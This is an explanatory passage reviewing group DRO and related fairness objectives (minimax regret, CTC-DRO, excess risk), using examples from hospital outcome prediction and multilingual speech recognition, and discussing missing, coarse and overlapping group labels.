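Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran the most direct test on demographic groups in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*. They used records of 212,140 patients at Stanford to predict death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, and readmission within 30 days. They also predicted deaths in two intensive-care databases with 21,139 and 30,680 patients. For each task, they grouped patients by race and ethnicity, by sex, and by age.

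The baseline was ordinary training on data from all groups. The alternatives were a separate model for each group, balanced sampling, choosing settings by worst-group performance, and five versions of group DRO. With few exceptions, the alternatives did not beat the baseline overall, in the worst group or in any individual group.

In predicting deaths at Stanford, group DRO's only improvement was slightly better calibration for patients aged 75 to 90, meaning that predicted probabilities were closer to actual death rates. When patients were grouped by age, it often made predictions worse for younger patients. Balanced sampling did more for Black patients, lowering their calibration error by 0.0035. Under ordinary training, that error was 0.0065, compared with 0.0027 for all patients.

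The group with the highest loss may not be the one the model serves worst. About 0.7% of patients aged 18 to 30 died in hospital, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75 to 90. A model that assigned every patient their age group's death rate would have a cross-entropy loss of 0.041 in the younger group and 0.170 in the older one. Group DRO would therefore give the older group more weight, even though such a model could not distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk patients within either group. The trained model ranked patients by risk about equally well in the two groups, with an AUC of 0.73 in each. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.

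Pfohl and colleagues tried a version of group DRO that subtracts the loss explained by each group's death rate. Among the versions for age groups, it did the least damage, but it still didn't beat ordinary training. To improve predictions for a group, they recommend collecting more data from it or recording information that makes the outcome easier to predict.

These results don't rule out a benefit elsewhere. The datasets were large and the networks flexible, so there may have been little conflict between groups for min-max training to resolve. Small groups also made differences hard to detect. The youngest Stanford group had about 170 deaths, only a quarter of which would be in the test set.

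### Speech recognition across languages

A lower loss doesn't always mean better predictions. When Fodeh and colleagues tested standard group DRO on patient messages, it lowered the average group loss compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but it also lowered the F1 score.

The mismatch is worse in speech recognition. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) trained models to transcribe several languages at once, with each language as a group. Speech models often use a loss called CTC, which is based on the total probability of all the ways to align a transcript with the audio and tends to be higher for longer recordings. The Spanish recordings were long, so group DRO gave Spanish a high weight even though the model transcribed it better than most other languages.

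The researchers fine-tuned two large speech models, MMS and XLS-R, on five sets of six languages, with one hour of training audio per language. They also fine-tuned both models on two of the sets with whatever extra audio was available, making 14 comparisons in all. The table gives MMS's character error rate on the worst-served language with one hour of audio per language. The language named is the worst one under ordinary training.

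| Worst language | Ordinary training | Group DRO | CTC-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min Nan Chinese | 60.8% | 86.6% | 56.8% |
| Cantonese | 49.4% | 55.5% | 44.4% |
| Korean | 34.2% | 34.0% | 31.3% |
| Sindhi | 24.0% | 21.8% | 18.4% |
| Japanese | 90.0% | 62.2% | 57.5% |

Group DRO raised the error of the worst-served language in seven of the 14 comparisons and lowered it in the other seven, and it raised the average error in all 14. CTC-DRO lowered the worst-served language's error in all 14. The largest reduction was from 97.2% to 51.4%, for XLS-R with extra audio.

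CTC-DRO makes two changes. It fills each batch with about the same total length of audio, and it divides a group's loss by λ_i + α before the exponential update, where λ_i is the group's current weight and α is a positive constant. With α = 0.1, a language whose weight is 0.9 has its loss divided by 1, while one whose weight is 0.1 has its loss divided by 0.2, so the second loss counts five times as much in the update. This keeps one language from taking all the weight. For the MMS model in the last row of the table, removing the matched batches raised the worst error from 57.5% to 84.6%, and removing the new update raised it to 102.1%. The error rate can exceed 100% because a model can insert extra characters.

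The new update also changes the objective. If α is close to zero, the weights settle in proportion to the losses, and the step on w is then proportional to the gradient of the sum of squared losses. This objective lies between the average loss and the maximum loss. The best results for the worst-served language therefore came from a method that doesn't strictly minimise the worst group's loss.

### When one group is harder to predict

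Long recordings are one reason for a persistently high loss. Another is that a group's outcomes may be partly random, given what the model knows. Suppose the lowest risk that any available model can reach is 0.40 in group A and 0.05 in group B, and the model has one parameter w between 0 and 1:

R_A(w) = 0.40 + 0.3(1 − w)²

R_B(w) = 0.05 + 0.3w²

The min-max solution is w = 1, which puts all the weight on group A because its risk is still the highest. Group A's risk is then 0.40, which no model can improve on, and group B's is 0.35, seven times its lowest possible value. At w = 0.9, group A's risk would be only 0.003 higher and group B's 0.057 lower, but this is worse under the min-max objective, which counts only the higher of the two risks.

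Minimising the worst excess risk means subtracting each group's lowest possible risk before taking the maximum. In this example, the solution is w = 0.5, where both groups have an excess risk of 0.075. The table also shows where CTC-DRO's weights would settle with α = 0.1.

| Objective | Risk in A | Risk in B | Worst excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group risk | 0.400 | 0.350 | 0.300 |
| CTC-DRO weights | 0.425 | 0.202 | 0.152 |
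| Worst excess risk | 0.475 | 0.125 | 0.075 |

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) proposed this objective under the name minimax regret. In the paper's example, everyone in the first group has the value 0.1, values in the second are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model must predict either 0.3 or 0.6 for everyone. With squared loss, predicting 0.3 gives a risk of 0.04 in the first group and 0.29 in the second, while predicting 0.6 gives 0.25 and 0.26. Minimax regret selects 0.3, whereas min-max training selects 0.6, which lowers the second group's risk by 0.03 but raises the first group's by 0.21.

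Agarwal and Zhang also give a case where minimax regret does worse than ordinary min-max training. One model has risks of 0.5 and 0.9 in two groups, and another has risks just above 0.5 and 0.4. The second is almost as good for the first group and far better for the other. But a third model has zero risk in the first group, so the second model's worst excess risk is just above 0.5, while the first model's is exactly 0.5. Minimax regret therefore selects the first model, and Agarwal and Zhang accept that the second, which ordinary min-max training selects, is arguably the right choice.

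Minimax regret, which subtracts each group's lowest achievable risk before comparing groups, can even leave a group worse off than before training. In data from North Dakota, *Maximin Relative Improvement* finds that knowing people's education can reduce prediction error about three times as much for women as for men. If the possible reductions are 3 units for women and 1 unit for men, minimax regret gives women 58% of theirs, which leaves their error 1.26 units above its minimum. Men's error is about as far above its own minimum, which is more than their entire possible reduction, so it ends up above the baseline by 28% of that reduction. The paper instead maximises the smallest share of its possible improvement that any group receives.

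Excess risk also requires an estimate of each group's lowest risk. Agarwal and Zhang's method trains a model to completion in every round. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) instead trains one extra model per group alongside the main one. For convex losses, the number of samples it needs grows at the same rate as for group DRO, up to logarithmic factors. But with six groups and a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the extra models would take up at least 31 gigabytes. Yu and colleagues estimate each group's lowest training loss first and then keep only one number per group, but their guarantee also requires convexity. Bartelds and colleagues, who worked on speech, knew of no simple model that could supply reliable estimates, so they changed the weight update instead.

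Overestimating a group's lowest possible risk can harm that group. If we estimate group A's as 0.45, which is too high, its excess risk looks smaller than it is, and the solution moves to risks of 0.502 in A and 0.102 in B. This could easily happen to a small group, since a model trained on few examples will probably perform worse than the best possible model.

Excess-risk objectives also raise a moral problem, because the lowest possible risk depends on what information the data contains. If a hospital keeps poorer records of one group, that group's outcomes are harder to predict, and an excess-risk objective treats the resulting errors as unavoidable. Min-max training at least counts those errors in the group's risk, although it can't repair the records either.

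### Do the gains come from harming other groups?

Lowering the worst group's training loss sometimes helps that group in practice. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* includes an artificial task in which the model got almost all examples from the small groups wrong before correction and about half right after group DRO, but its accuracy on the large groups fell.

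When min-max training works as intended, one group does worse so that the worst-off group can have a lower risk, so this isn't levelling down in the sense used by Mittelstadt and colleagues.

The defence fails when the worst-off group doesn't gain on new data. In the seven comparisons where group DRO raised the worst-served language's error, it also raised the average error. In the Stanford data, accuracy fell for younger patients and barely rose for older ones. The objective was meant to help the worst-off, but the outcome was close to levelling down. Comparing each group's results on held-out data with those from ordinary training would reveal this before anyone used the model.

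Other results show that large groups don't have to do worse. CTC-DRO had the lowest average error in 13 of the 14 comparisons, so most of its gains for the worst language did not come at the expense of the average. *EQPO* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning method for medical models that gives some groups of patients more influence on training. Its F1 score was higher than GRPO's for 25 of 33 demographic groups, including large ones. The other eight didn't improve, and the method doesn't minimise the worst group's loss, so this is only indirect support for min-max training.

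Reweighting can also hurt the minority it might seem to protect. In *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), whenever positive answers were more common in one group than in the other, reweighting the training data raised that group's rate of missed positives. When the group was a minority, the rate rose by 3.9 to 6.2 percentage points, while overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. With a decision tree, reweighting turned a gap of 0.3 points between the groups into one of 4.3 points in the opposite direction. Min-max training on missed positives would raise the minority's weight after such an increase, but training on overall loss might not.

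### Missing, coarse and overlapping group labels

Group DRO requires group labels during training, which organisations often lack or may not collect. Approximate labels can be enough. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the celebrity experiment, replacing the gender label with whether the person wore lipstick and four irrelevant features, such as glasses. This made 64 groups. Accuracy in the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for ordinary training with the same strong regularisation. However, few demographic attributes have a substitute as close as lipstick is for gender in photographs of celebrities.

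*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) describes GEORGE, a method that infers groups by clustering examples by an ordinary network's internal features. It then runs group DRO on the clusters and picks the model that does best on its worst cluster, without ever using true group labels. The clusters may not match any group that people care about, so a low worst-cluster loss does not guarantee that the model does well on a given demographic group.

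Yang and colleagues recommend choosing settings without group labels by picking the model with the best accuracy on its worst answer class. On six datasets, this came within 1.8 points on average of choosing by the true worst group, while choosing by overall accuracy fell 15 points short. The method works when the badly served group also has a rare answer, but it can't detect a model that serves men and women differently if it is equally accurate on both answers.

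Coarse labels hide differences inside a group. The "Other" category in the Stanford data, which had the highest death rate of any racial or ethnic category (2.9%), combined Native American patients, Pacific Islanders, people who declined to answer and people whose race was unknown. A model could perform very badly for one of these subgroups without raising the category's average loss much.

Groups can also overlap, as women and Black patients do. The min-max objective still makes sense if each person counts towards every group they belong to. However, the risk for Black patients is an average over Black women and Black men, so it can be acceptable even when the risk for one of them is high. Treating every combination as a separate group solves this but makes the groups very small. Splitting the 8,189 Black patients at Stanford by sex and six age bands gives about 680 people per group and,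 at the overall death rate for Black patients, about 14 deaths per group, of which only three or four would be in the test set.

With groups this small, even identifying the worst-off one is difficult. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) reports that retraining an ordinary model with a different random seed changed which combined group was worst 53% to 64% of the time. The size of the measured harm also depends on the measure used. A method that adjusted a trained model's decisions for fairness lowered the worst combined group's accuracy by 13.3 points, but its balanced accuracy by only 3.2 points. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on people whose true answer is "yes" and the accuracy on those whose true answer is "no".
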